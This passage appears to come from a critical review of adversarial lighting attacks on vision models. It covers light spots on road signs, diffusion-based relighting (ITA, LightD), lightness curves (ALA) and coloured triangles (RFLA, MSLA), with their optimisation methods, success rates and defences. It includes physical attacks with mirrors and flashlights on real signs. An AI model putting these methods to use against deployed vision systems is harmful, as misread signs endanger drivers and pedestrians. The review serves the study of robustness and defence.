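Hsiao and colleagues tested other shapes of light with the same search, on 100 pictures from each collection and with 120 queries per picture.

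| Shape of light | Settings | GTSRB success | LISA success | Average time on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 81.3% | 63.2% | 7.4 s |
| Ellipse | 5 | 82.3% | 50.5% | 46.2 s |
| Triangle | 6 | 68.8% | 29.5% | 28.6 s |
| Quadrilateral | 8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 49.2 s |
| Pentagon | 10 | 79.2% | 43.1% | 84.5 s |

Estimated gradients found harmful triangles, so the method can be used on polygons, but triangles did worst on both collections. Shapes with more settings also get fewer steps for the same budget, about 10 for a triangle and 20 for a circle. Fewer steps can't fully explain the triangles' poor results, because pentagons get only six steps and still do better.

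The most informative result is that ellipses had a success rate 12.7 points lower than circles on LISA. Every circle is also an ellipse, so the best ellipse must be at least as harmful as the best circle, and the gap can only come from the search failing to find spots that exist. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that circles may also work well because perfect circles are rare in the training pictures, but the gap shows how much a success rate at a fixed budget depends on the search.

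They also compared their search with a particle swarm and with random restarts, after adapting both to spots of light. Theirs produced slightly lower losses at first and consistently higher ones as the number of queries grew. But they report that, beyond about 120 queries, a higher loss rarely led to more misclassifications, so their search's advantage is largest where it has little effect on the outcome. *RFLA* (2023), an attack with reflected light that builds its shapes from points on a circle, uses a particle swarm, so attacks using circles do not need gradient estimates. Neither paper shows that its search would work better on the other's problem.

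### Results by day and night

Hsiao and colleagues attacked two networks per collection. CNN-1 has the same design as the network Zhong and colleagues attacked, and CNN-2 is a more accurate public model that Hsiao's team retrained for LISA. Hsiao's team labeled pictures with an average L above 60 as day and those between 10 and 30 as night, and left out the rest.

| Collection and light | Network | Clean accuracy | Success, 40 queries | Success, 120 queries | Success, 400 queries |
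|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, day | CNN-1 | 91.5% | 50.4% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| GTSRB, day | CNN-2 | 98.5% | 49.2% | 60.9% | 71.9% |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-1 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-2 | 98.8% | 85.6% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| LISA, day | CNN-1 | 99.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| LISA, day | CNN-2 | 99.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LISA, night | CNN-1 | 99.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
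| LISA, night | CNN-2 | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

At 120 queries, the budget Hsiao and colleagues recommend, the eight success rates range from 60.9% to 98.8%. They report an average of 79%, though the unweighted mean is 81.9%. In their abstract, they claim a success rate "exceeding 70% across all digital datasets". All eight rates exceed 70% only at 400 queries, since CNN-2 on German signs by day was still at 69.9% with 320.

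They chose 120 queries because success "saturates" there in almost every case. German signs by day are an exception, as both networks lose another 10 or 11 points between 120 and 400 queries. Small differences between budgets mean little, since one rate fell from 68.4% to 66.8% when the budget rose from 160 queries to 200.

The attack succeeds about 30 percentage points more often on night pictures of German signs than on day pictures. Hsiao and colleagues write that LISA lacks this trend, probably because its training pictures include many taken at night. Their figures support that for CNN-1, whose day and night results differ by only 5 points, but CNN-2's differ by 26. Contrast probably also contributes to the night results, because the same lamp changes a dark sign far more than a sunlit one. With only 40 queries, enough for six or seven steps, the attack still fooled CNN-1 on 93.8% of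 the German night pictures, so harmful spots on those signs must be easy to find.

The success rates may include pictures that the network already misclassified before the attack, but given the clean accuracies, these are at most 8.5% of the pictures in any row.

### Four signs on a campus

For the physical test, Hsiao and colleagues chose four working road signs on their campus in Taiwan. They filmed 20 seconds of light falling on each sign, fine-tuned the generator on that video, and searched in simulation for a spot of light that would fool the classifier. They then reproduced the spot using sunlight reflected from a round mirror by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four signs in both conditions. For example, it classified a "general caution" sign as "right-of-way at the next intersection" with 62% confidence by day and 99% at night.

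Success on four signs out of four is weak evidence about signs in general. An attack that worked on only 47% of signs would still succeed on all four randomly chosen signs about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). These four all stood on one campus, so they were not a random sample. The labels come from the German collection, so the signs probably differed somewhat from those the classifier was trained on.

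Hsiao and colleagues also don't describe a control in which the light fell on a random part of the sign, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. This matters because plain white light did almost as well as the evolved pattern on Nichols and Jasper's toy airplane. The test does show that a simulated spot can still work on a real sign, at least after the generator has been trained on video of that sign. An attacker would need to visit and light each target beforehand.

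### Defences

Three of the four defences clean up the picture before the classifier processes it. One compresses it as a JPEG, one resizes and pads it at random (R&P), and one passes it through a network trained to remove adversarial changes (NRP). The fourth, adversarial training, retrains the classifier on pictures that the attack produced. The table shows success rates on day pictures at 120 queries.

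| Network | No defence | JPEG | R&P | NRP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, CNN-1 | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| GTSRB, CNN-2 | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| LISA, CNN-1 | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| LISA, CNN-2 | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

Cleaning the picture changed the attack's success rate by no more than 6 points, and in seven of the twelve cases it raised it. Cleaning methods target fine patterns of noise, and a bright spot is too large and smooth for them to remove.

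Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to between 12% and 21%. This defense looks far stronger than the random-shadow training of Zhong and colleagues, after which the shadow attack still succeeded on most images. That may be because Hsiao and colleagues trained on spots their search had found instead of random ones, but the attacks, networks and query budgets also differ. The same generator made the training and test pictures, so the retrained networks may have learned its particular style of light. Hsiao and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after retraining or any test of the retrained networks on real signs, and their table covers only day pictures at the smaller budget.

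### Errors with no attacker

Hsiao and colleagues write that natural light attacks "may happen even without any attackers". Their example is a car at night that misreads a dim stop sign because its own headlights reflect from it. This is plausible, but the attack results show only that a harmful spot exists for most signs. How often such errors happen by accident depends on two other quantities:

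accidental error rate = share of sign sightings with such a spot × share of those spots that cause an error

The search measures neither factor. Its quick successes at night suggest that the second factor may be large for dark signs, but a proper estimate would need spots drawn from real traffic. The best evidence would be pairs of photographs of the same signs, with and without light that fell on them by chance, taken at many places and times.

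The closest existing data are images of sun glare. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, collected 2,157 pictures of American signs from dashboard cameras around Orlando. They used the 18 minutes and 11 seconds of video that contained both glare and a sign, about 0.75% of the total 40 hours and 25 minutes. They note that LISA and GTSRB contain no sun glare, so networks trained on those collections get no examples of it.

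Gray and colleagues trained seven detectors, which have to find a sign as well as label it, and tested them on the glare pictures. Detectors trained on LISA averaged 34.7 out of 100 on a standard detection score, those trained on glare pictures averaged 59.2, and those trained on both averaged 67.9. Glare may explain much of the gap, but training on the new pictures also familiarised the detectors with the cameras and roads used for the test pictures. A comparison with the same signs in ordinary light would separate these effects.

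These pictures probably also do not test a lit spot on a sign. Gray and colleagues describe the glare as on or near the signs, but a later survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), found that most of it is in the sky. Glare in the sky sends light straight into the camera and can wash out the picture, while the natural light attack changes the light a sign reflects.

Crash investigations have the same limitation. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system in conditions that included glare and airborne dust. In further crashes the review found, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. None of this involves a misread sign, but it does show that poor visibility, including glare, can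 contribute to serious failures without anyone attacking the camera.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the greatest distance at which the system can classify objects in clear conditions and in glare. If the regulator also had the number of miles driven in glare, it could estimate how often glare causes a crash. An estimate for misread signs would require a record of the signs, including those the car misread without crashing.

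## Relighting the whole image

A relighting attack changes the light across the whole image, as nightfall or a new lamp would, whereas shadow and natural-light attacks leave most of the image unchanged. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which adds a few virtual lamps to a photograph, uses a diffusion model to redraw it under them, and searches for lamp settings that make a CLIP-style classifier err. ITA needs only score-based black-box access. Two other attacks, ALA and LightD, need white-box access because they use the target model's gradients.

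### The light map

Each lamp in ITA has four settings: a position (xᵢ, yᵢ), an intensity Iᵢ and a radius rᵢ. Its light fades with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so at a point z of the picture lamp i contributes

Fᵢ(z) = Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²)

and the light map is the sum over all N lamps:

F(z) = F₁(z) + F₂(z) + … + F_N(z)

A lamp with an intensity of 0.8 and a radius of 40 pixels adds 0.8 to the map at the lamp's centre, 0.49 at 40 pixels away, 0.11 at 80 and 0.01 at 120. Liu and colleagues prefer this gradual fading to the on-or-off masks of earlier attacks, which can leave visible edges.

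The attack used three lamps, so the search adjusts 12 numbers, twice as many as in the shadow attack. A lamp can be anywhere in the picture, with an intensity between 0.5 and 1.0 and a radius between 10 and 50 pixels. These limits probably make most light maps dark, because even a lamp with the largest radius falls to half strength 59 pixels from its centre. The test photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which 640 by 480 pixels is a common size. On a map of that size, three lamps with the largest radius would light only about 11% of the area to half strength or more.

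### How IC-Light redraws the picture

The light map is flat and contains no information about the scene's shape. A real lamp beside a dog would light one side of the animal, cast a shadow on the floor and barely reach the far wall. ITA relies on IC-Light to produce such effects, a diffusion model described in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2025).

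An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. IC-Light then generates a new latent by denoising, guided by the photograph's latent and by a description of the light, which can include text. A decoder turns the result back into pixels, so every pixel of the output is new, even where the light has hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues trained IC-Light on more than 10 million images. These included ordinary photographs with artificially relit copies, renderings of 3D objects, and pictures from light stages, which photograph a subject under one lamp at a time. The training relies on the fact that light adds up. If I(L) is the picture under lighting L, in raw brightness values, then

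I(L₁ + L₂) = I(L₁) + I(L₂)

The brightness of a room with two lamps on is the sum of its brightness with each lamp on alone. During training, the program split the lighting into two random parts and penalised the model if its prediction for the whole did not match a combination of its predictions for the parts. Ordinary image files do not store raw brightness, so a small extra network learned to combine the two predictions. The penalty discourages the model from changing an object's paint colour or anything else besides the light.

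Zhang and colleagues measured the penalty's benefit on 50,000 new renderings with LPIPS, a distance between two pictures that is computed from the internal features of a trained network and is 0 for identical pictures. The average distance from the correct relit picture was 0.193 without the penalty and 0.103 with it. The remaining error is considerable. The full model's signal-to-noise ratio of 23.72 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 6.5% of the full brightness range, or 17 steps on the 256-step scale.

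Some of this error affects the objects themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that diffusion models tend to introduce randomness into image contents, and a version of IC-Light trained without the ordinary photographs sometimes turned yellow hats black. *AD-Relight* (2026) describes the full IC-Light model's response to light as only approximately linear, and says that diffusion relighting often fails on advertising banners inserted into a scene, giving them the colour of the floor. Cai, Huang and colleagues' slides for their relighting method show IC-Light among baselines that alter the subject's identity or light it from the wrong direction, and *Lux Post Facto* (2025) shows it producing artifacts. Both teams were promoting rival methods and had reason to choose unflattering examples, but their complaints are consistent with the general weakness that Zhang and colleagues admit.

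ITA's control over the light may also be loose. According to the *IC-Light* project page, the "lighting preference" in the public version sets only the starting point of the denoising. For light from the left, denoising starts from a latent that is white on the left and black on the right. If ITA's map enters the model this way, it guides the lighting without fully determining it, but Liu and colleagues say only that the encoder processes the light source together with the photograph.

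### What the search rewards

For a relit picture X′, let Vⱼ be the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of label j, and let t be the true label. The adversarial loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in the natural light attack:

L_adv = −ln( exp(V_t) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ) )

Two penalties accompany it. The perceptual penalty is an LPIPS distance, where f_l(X) stands for the features of picture X at layer l of the trained network:

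L_perc = Σ_l ‖f_l(X) − f_l(X′)‖²

The distance penalty keeps the lamps from gathering in one place, where they would act as a single lamp:

L_dis = Σ_{i<j} max(0, δ − ‖Λᵢ − Λⱼ‖), with δ = 50

Here Λᵢ stands for all four settings of lamp i, so the formula counts differences in radius and intensity as distance too. Two equally bright lamps in the same place with radii of 10 and 50 count as 40 units apart, so their penalty is 10 instead of 50.

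Liu and colleagues write the total as L_adv + 0.1·L_perc + 0.01·L_dis and say that the attack maximises it. Taken literally, this would reward distorted pictures and bunched lamps, while minimising the same sum would help the classifier. They presumably meant

maximise L_adv − 0.1·L_perc − 0.01·L_dis

A more important uncertainty is whether the program's loss includes the factor of 100 by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. The printed loss omits it, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether their program does too. For the invented dog from the opening section, the new light raises L_adv by 1.24 with the factor but by only 0.017 without it. The perceptual penalty for an LPIPS distance of 0.3 is 0.03 in both cases, which is negligible beside the first gain but larger than the second. Liu and colleagues chose the penalty's weight of 0.1 by comparing example pictures.

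### Searching with CMA-ES

ITA searches with the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, or CMA-ES, a gradient-free method. A particle swarm remembers good points, while CMA-ES maintains a probability distribution over possible lamp settings and gradually moves it towards settings that work. The distribution is a normal one, with a mean μ, a covariance matrix C and a step size σ. Each round has three steps:

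1. **Sample.** Draw 20 lists q of 12 numbers each from the distribution. Convert each list into lamp settings with Λ = A·tanh(q) + B, which keeps every setting within its limits. For intensity, A would be 0.25 and B 0.75, so the result always lies between 0.5 and 1.0.
2. **Score.** Have IC-Light redraw the photograph under each of the 20 light maps, submit the results to CLIP, and compute the total objective for each one.
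3. **Update.** Rank the 20 lists and use the better ones to change the distribution.

The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* gives the updates as

μ ← Σᵢ wᵢ·qᵢ

C ← (1 − c)·C + c·Σᵢ wᵢ·(qᵢ − μ)(qᵢ − μ)ᵀ

σ ← σ·exp( c_σ·(‖p‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1) )

where wᵢ are weights that favour the best lists, and c and c_σ are learning rates. The first formula moves the centre of the search towards the best candidates. The second records which settings vary together among them. If good candidates tend to have a brighter first lamp whenever the second is further left, later samples will follow that pattern.

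The third formula changes how widely the next samples spread. The vector p accumulates the recent moves of the mean, so it is long when those moves point in the same direction and short when they cancel out. The formula compares the length of p with the average length of a vector of 12 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, about 3.4. The search takes larger steps when p is longer than this average and smaller steps when it is shorter.

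CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank the candidates, so the scores do not have to change smoothly, as they must for Hsiao and colleagues' estimated gradients. This is useful if a small move of a lamp makes IC-Light produce a noticeably different image.

The search runs for up to 200 rounds but stops early if the best score no longer improves. A full run on one photograph needs 4,000 redrawn pictures and 4,000 queries, compared with the 120 queries that Hsiao and colleagues recommend for their spot of light. According to the supplement, one photograph takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, or 0.6 seconds per redrawn picture in a full run. The 300 test photographs took 24 hours on eight RTX 4090 cards. That is close to the 25 hours needed for one search per photograph (300 × 40 minutes ÷ 8), so separate attacks on all four CLIP models would take about four days.

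### Two lamps, three lamps and a missing control

Liu and colleagues tested how the attack's settings affected its success rate. The rate rose with the number of rounds and levelled off at about 200, and sampling more than 20 candidates per round brought no further benefit. The attack fooled OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, most often with two lamps, although the main experiments used three.

A third lamp gives the search 12 numbers to adjust instead of 8 within the same budget, so it may find good settings less often, as happened with the ellipses in Hsiao and colleagues' tests. Three lamps also can't reproduce a two-lamp setting, because no lamp can go below an intensity of 0.5. The third lamp must add light somewhere, and that light may help the classifier. Either way, the main results probably understate what ITA can do.

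The experiments have two baselines, the original photographs and IC-Light redraws with randomly placed lamps. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a redraw under neutral light, which would help separate the effect of the lighting from that of the redrawing. Random lamps reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 71% before any search, and some of that loss may come from IC-Light altering the objects. A search through thousands of redraws could also select those in which the objects changed most. Liu and colleagues did not try to reproduce the lighting with real lamps.

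### ALA: a new lightness for every pixel

The Adversarial Lightness Attack changes the whole picture without lamps or a diffusion model. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *ALA*, convert the picture to LAB, leave a and b alone, and give every pixel a new L according to a curve. The curve consists of T = 64 straight pieces, and the attack controls the slope θ of each one. With L rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a pixel whose lightness x falls in piece t receives the new lightness

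F(x) = [θₜ·(x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θₜ₋₁)/T] / θ̄

where θ̄ is the average slope. Dividing by it makes the curve end at 1.

Photo-editing programs normally require every slope to be positive, so that lighter pixels stay lighter than darker ones. ALA drops this rule. For example, a curve of four pieces with slopes of 1, 1, −0.5 and 2.5 lowers a wall's lightness from 0.75 to 0.375 but leaves the door beside it at 0.5, so the wall becomes darker than the door. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept such reversals because moving or adding a lamp can cause them.

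The attack starts with random slopes and adjusts them over 100 steps using the target network's gradients. One constraint keeps the new values within the lightness range of the original picture. Another discourages flat pieces, which would give many different pixels nearly the same lightness. Huang and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet50 with 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Version of ALA | Success rate | LPIPS distance from original |
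|---|---|---|
| Rising curve only | 84.3% | 0.072 |
| Rising curve, both constraints | 74.0% | 0.039 |
| Reversals and random start, no constraints | 99.0% | 0.195 |
| Reversals, random start and both constraints | 97.5% | 0.124 |

The full attack did about as well on three other convolutional networks, with success rates between 96.2% and 99.1%. The version with a rising curve and both constraints comes closest to an ordinary contrast adjustment, and it still fooled ResNet50 on about three photographs in four.

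It is less clear whether ALA simulates lighting. Its curve does not depend on position, so two pixels of equal lightness always receive the same new value, wherever they are in the image. This is more like adjusting a camera's tone settings than turning on a lamp, which brightens only the surfaces it reaches.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack with real light on 50 objects. They photographed each object, computed an attack image using a simpler curve of 16 pieces, arranged lamps until the scene resembled that image, and photographed it again. The attack succeeded on 80% of the objects. They report no comparison with arbitrary lamp positions, so part of this success may come from changing the lighting at all, rather than from matching the attack image.

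They also trained ResNet50 further on 6,000 attack images mixed with original ones. Its accuracy on a standard set of pictures with altered brightness rose from 58.9% to 62.0%. The comparison is with the network before the extra training, so some or all of the gain may come from training longer rather than from the attack images.

### LightD: gradients through IC-Light

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, combined gradients with IC-Light. Their attack, LightD, targets models that write captions or answer questions about pictures. It has four stages:

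1. ChatGPT examines the photograph and chooses a start colour, an end colour and a direction for the light.
2. A program paints a light image, a smooth blend from one colour to the other. IC-Light relights the photograph, using the light image in place of a background.
3. The attack adjusts the two colours and their mixing weight by following gradients.
4. It then adjusts the pixels of the light image itself.

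Stages 3 and 4 both try to increase a score J. One part of J is the target model's error on the correct text, and the other is the similarity between the relit and original pictures according to a CLIP image encoder. In the fourth stage, the attack makes M = 5 resized copies of the light image L, relights the photograph with each to get R₁ to R₅, and updates

L ← L + α·sign( ∇_L Σⱼ J(Rⱼ) )

Here ∇_L is the gradient with respect to the light image, and the sign function moves every value up or down by the same small step α.

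Each denoising step in a diffusion model is a neural network followed by simple arithmetic, so the chain rule can be used to compute a gradient through the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues write that they use CMA-ES because IC-Light contains a diffusion model and is therefore non-differentiable. Their claim about diffusion models is wrong as a general statement, and it is difficult to reconcile with LightD.

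The main obstacles are memory and time. A program normally stores the intermediate results of every step to compute a gradient, and *DiG-IN* (2023) notes that good pictures need at least 20 steps, too many to store. It uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some results and recomputes the rest but still gives exact gradients. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) instead uses a reversible form of diffusion, which can recover each earlier state from a later one without storing it. Both approaches are still slow, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) proposes a shortcut that avoids most of the calculation. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier attack, DiffAttack, that sends a classifier's loss back through the denoising process to change a picture's latent.

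CMA-ES is still a sensible choice for ITA. Gradients through IC-Light help only an attacker who has white-box access to the classifier, and ITA does not need that access. A gradient-free search over 12 settings is practical, though slow. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* also uses a black-box attack, which changes indoor lighting to disrupt agents that navigate by verbal instructions.

### LightD's results

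Yang and colleagues adapted ALA to the same targets by making it maximise J, and ran both attacks on 1,000 pictures from each collection. For captions, the table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the wording matches human captions and give more weight to unusual phrases. For questions, it gives the share of correct answers. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Task and collection | Target model | Clean | ALA | LightD |
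|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | CLIPCap | 1.094 | 0.839 | 0.211 |
| Captions, COCO | BLIP | 1.355 | 1.251 | 0.502 |
| Captions, COCO | BLIP2 | 1.330 | 1.178 | 0.811 |
| Captions, Flickr30K | CLIPCap | 0.433 | 0.301 | 0.086 |
| Captions, Flickr30K | BLIP | 0.674 | 0.611 | 0.190 |
| Captions, Flickr30K | BLIP2 | 0.745 | 0.620 | 0.417 |
| Questions, COCO | BLIP | 86.5% | 79.8% | 58.3% |
| Questions, COCO | BLIP2 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 40.3% |
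| Questions, DAQUAR | BLIP | 24.2% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Questions, DAQUAR | BLIP2 | 15.9% | 12.0% | 8.5% |

LightD lowered scores more than ALA in every row. On COCO captions, it cut CLIPCap's score by 81%, compared with 23% for ALA. BLIP2 was the most robust, but LightD still cut its score by 39%. The DAQUAR results are less informative because both models answered most of the questions wrongly even with clean images. Other attacks in the study sometimes outperformed LightD. EdgeFool, which exaggerates fine detail, cut CLIPCap's COCO score slightly further, to 0.200, and an attack that shifts colours was more effective against BLIP2 on DAQUAR.

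Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, a formula that rates a picture without comparing it with an original, with lower scores being better. On COCO captions, LightD's pictures scored better than ALA's in attacks on CLIPCap (8.65 versus 9.81) and BLIP2 (8.35 versus 9.65), but much worse in attacks on BLIP (9.78 versus 5.79).

The clean photographs' scores are a reason to distrust these results. In the CLIPCap test they scored 9.53, worse than LightD's altered versions, so a better NIQE score cannot mean the light looks more natural. The clean COCO score also differed between tests, at 5.79 in the BLIP test. NIQE does not depend on the target model, so the tests must have used different photographs or prepared them differently.

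### What the light image contributes

Yang and colleagues then ran the two optimisation stages separately, using BLIP2 and COCO captions.

| What the attack optimises | CIDEr | Share of the full drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean photographs) | 1.330 | – |
| Colours and mixing weight | 1.136 | 37% |
| Light image | 0.868 | 89% |
| Both | 0.811 | 100% |

Optimising the light image alone produces nearly all of LightD's effect. When LightD optimised only the colours and their weight, it reached 1.136, barely better than ALA's 1.178 on the same model and collection. LightD's large advantage over ALA in this test therefore comes from editing the light image.

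The result also partly makes up for a missing control. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang's team reported how the target performs when IC-Light redraws a photograph before any optimisation. But the version of Yang's attack that optimised only the colours includes such a redraw, and it lowered the caption score by just 0.194 points. The redraw alone probably lowered BLIP2's score by no more than that, since the optimisation was meant to add to the damage. This estimate does not apply to ITA, which used different light and attacked classifiers.

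ChatGPT contributed little. Replacing its suggestions with random colours changed the score only from 0.811 to 0.829. Using five resized copies of the light image instead of one had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 0.954 to 0.811. Yang and colleagues say they used ChatGPT to keep the light natural, but they prompted it for lighting that will "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggested darker colours such as black.

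### When is a light image still lighting?

Two colours and a mixing weight can be described with seven numbers, but even a 224 by 224 pixel light image has 150,528 values. Yang and colleagues state no limit on how far those values may move from the original smooth blend, so after enough steps the light image could contain a fine pattern that no lamp would produce.

IC-Light might not filter out such a pattern. In the version that accepts a background, Zhang and colleagues join the background to the photograph at the network's input. A fine pattern in the background could therefore act as an adversarial example against IC-Light, making it redraw the object wrongly instead of lighting it differently. Yang and colleagues' checks do not rule this out, because neither CLIP similarity nor NIQE measures whether a change is physically possible.

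Other attacks restrict the light mathematically. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) describes lighting with spherical harmonics, a set of patterns over all directions that run from smooth to finely detailed. Matte surfaces blur the light that reaches them so strongly that the smoothest few patterns reproduce their appearance to within about 1% of pixel intensity. An attack that can adjust only these patterns cannot create pixel noise, even though it uses exact gradients. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) applies the same idea to portraits. Its relighting stage has nine coefficients and fixes two of them to avoid poor illumination, leaving seven free numbers, the same as LightD's third stage. (The full attack also adds ordinary pixel noise within a limit.)

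However, smoothness is too strict as a general definition. Sunlight through window blinds casts sharp stripes, and the shadow attack's triangle has hard edges that a piece of cardboard can reproduce. A looser definition would accept any light that real lamps and obstacles could cast on the scene. A projector would be a difficult case because it can cast almost any pattern, but few people would call the result natural lighting.

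One way to test LightD would be to shrink each finished light image to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the lighting maps on which Zhang and colleagues trained IC-Light, then enlarge it and repeat the relighting. If the captions were still wrong, broad changes of light would be enough to cause the errors; if they became correct, the attack would depend on fine detail in the light image. A stronger test would be to light a 3D model of the object the same way in a conventional renderer, which calculates the path of the light and cannot redraw the object.

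## Coloured light patches and rainy-day lighting

Two attacks from 2026 use the same 300 COCO photographs that Liu and colleagues used to test ITA. Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks (MSLA) blends one coloured triangle into the photograph. It builds on RFLA, an older attack that uses reflected light, and two researchers worked on both. The rainy-day attack adds streaks of rain and a map of brighter and darker areas. Neither of the 2026 attacks redraws the scene with a diffusion model.

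### RFLA, the forerunner

Projectors and lasers work poorly in daylight because the sun drowns them out. Donghua Wang's team, who presented *RFLA* at the vision conference ICCV in 2023, therefore used the sun as the lamp, with a mirror that reflects a patch of coloured light onto the target. In software, the patch is a flat shape filled with one colour. Inside the shape, the program computes

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × colour

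Wang's team call α the transparency, but it is the patch's opacity, ranging from invisible at α = 0 to completely replacing the pixels at α = 1. They capped α at 0.7 for every shape except thin lines so that the patch would not hide the picture.

The program places each shape's corners on a circle. For a triangle, it picks two points on the circle and adds the point directly opposite the first. One side is therefore a diameter, so by Thales' theorem every RFLA triangle has a right angle. The search adjusts nine numbers for a triangle: the circle's centre (two numbers) and radius, the three colour values, α and two angles.

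The search uses particle swarm optimisation with an extra pull towards the circle whose shapes have done best overall. It tests 50 circles of 50 shapes each for up to 200 rounds, so a failed search can take 500,000 queries.

Triangles changed the network's answer for 98.0% of images on average, across six conventional networks and 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Rectangles, pentagons and hexagons each changed it for more than 99%. These rates count any change from the network's first answer, even if that answer was wrong.

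Shapes with more corners may work better partly because they can cover more of the picture. The radius can reach 0.4 of the picture's shorter side, so in a square picture the largest triangle covers 16% of the area, the largest rectangle 32% and the largest hexagon 42%. The difference was much greater on stop signs, where the success rate against LISA-CNN rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons. Wang's team suggest that the larger affected area is one reason. GTSRB-CNN misclassified every stop sign under all four shapes.

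An appendix to *RFLA* compares the swarm with random search, using only white triangles. Random search succeeded on 81.5% of the images on average and the swarm on 95.1%. Most of these photographs therefore have so many harmful triangles that an unguided search can find one. Allowing colour added only about three percentage points. The attack was much worse at producing a wrong label chosen in advance, succeeding 18% to 23% of the time.

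JPEG compression reduced the triangles' success rate to 64% but changed the natural light attack's by no more than 6 points. One possible reason is that RFLA stops searching as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Many of its images may be so narrowly misclassified that a slight disturbance restores the right answer.

For the physical test, Wang's team printed six photographs, lit each with rectangles of light in eight colours, and took 48 pictures per light source from two metres away. The attack succeeded on 39 of the 48 pictures in sunlight and 42 of the 48 with a flashlight. The counts were the same for all three networks, although the search had used only one of them. Wang's team conclude that the attack transfers well between networks, but they report no control with an arbitrarily placed rectangle, and bright light alone may have made these six prints hard for any network to classify.

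### MSLA: a triangle with nine parameters

In MSLA, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, dropped the opposite-point rule. Three independent angles now set the three corners, so the triangle can have any shape. The full list of parameters is

Θ = (x, y, r, R, G, B, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃)

where x and y place the circle, r is its radius, R, G and B are the colour, and the three φ are the angles. The search does not adjust α, which stays at 0.5. The radius runs from 10 pixels to 0.2 of the picture's shorter side. Even the largest triangle therefore covers only about 5% of a square picture, a third of RFLA's maximum.

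A genetic algorithm searches for the best triangle, with 50 candidates in each generation. It chooses which candidates to combine by drawing a few and keeping the best, a method called tournament selection. The search ends when the classifier's top label is wrong or after 200 generations, so it makes at most about 10,000 queries.

The score to minimise, called the fitness function, is

fitness = ln(p_true + ε) − H, with H = −Σⱼ pⱼ · ln pⱼ

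p_true is the model's confidence in the true label, pⱼ is its confidence in label j, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. H is the entropy, which is 0 when all the confidence is on one label and largest when it is spread equally over all labels. The attack thus looks for triangles that lower the model's confidence in the true label and spread it over the others. For the invented dog picture from the opening section, the fitness is −0.69 in the original light and −2.24 in the new light.

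The entropy term can make the attack prefer a triangle that fails to fool the model over one that succeeds. Suppose the image shows a dog. With one triangle, the model gives 34% dog, 33% cat and 33% fox, and with another it gives 24% dog and 76% cat. Only the second fools the model, but the first has the better (lower) fitness, −2.18 against −1.98. This does no harm in practice because the search stops at the first wrong answer, whatever its fitness.

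### Opacity, size and fitness

Zhao and colleagues varied the patch's opacity (α) and size on all four CLIP-style classifiers. The success rate was low when α was below 0.3, much higher at 0.5, and had nearly levelled off by 0.7. Raising the limit on the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 of the image's shorter side also helped the attack considerably. A limit of 0.3 helped further, but they rejected it because the patch began to resemble a "broad global occlusion". With a limit of 0.3, a triangle can cover at most 12% of a square image.

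They also compared three fitness functions. Minimising ln(p_true + ε) instead of p_true lowered accuracy by a further 12 to 14 points on three of the models and by 3 points on OpenAI's CLIP. Adding the entropy term lowered accuracy by another 2 to 5 points.

The gain from the logarithm is puzzling, because a tournament's outcome depends only on which candidate has the lower score, and taking logarithms never changes that order. The two versions should therefore perform alike, apart from luck, and luck is unlikely to explain gaps of 12 points or more when each figure covers 300 separate searches.

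The two versions probably differed in some other way. Zhao and colleagues describe the second as suppressing the logit, and a search using the raw logit could well rank candidates differently from one using p_true, which also depends on the logits of all the other labels. Until someone explains the gap, the smaller gain from entropy is weak evidence that the entropy term itself helps.

### The triangle in front of a camera

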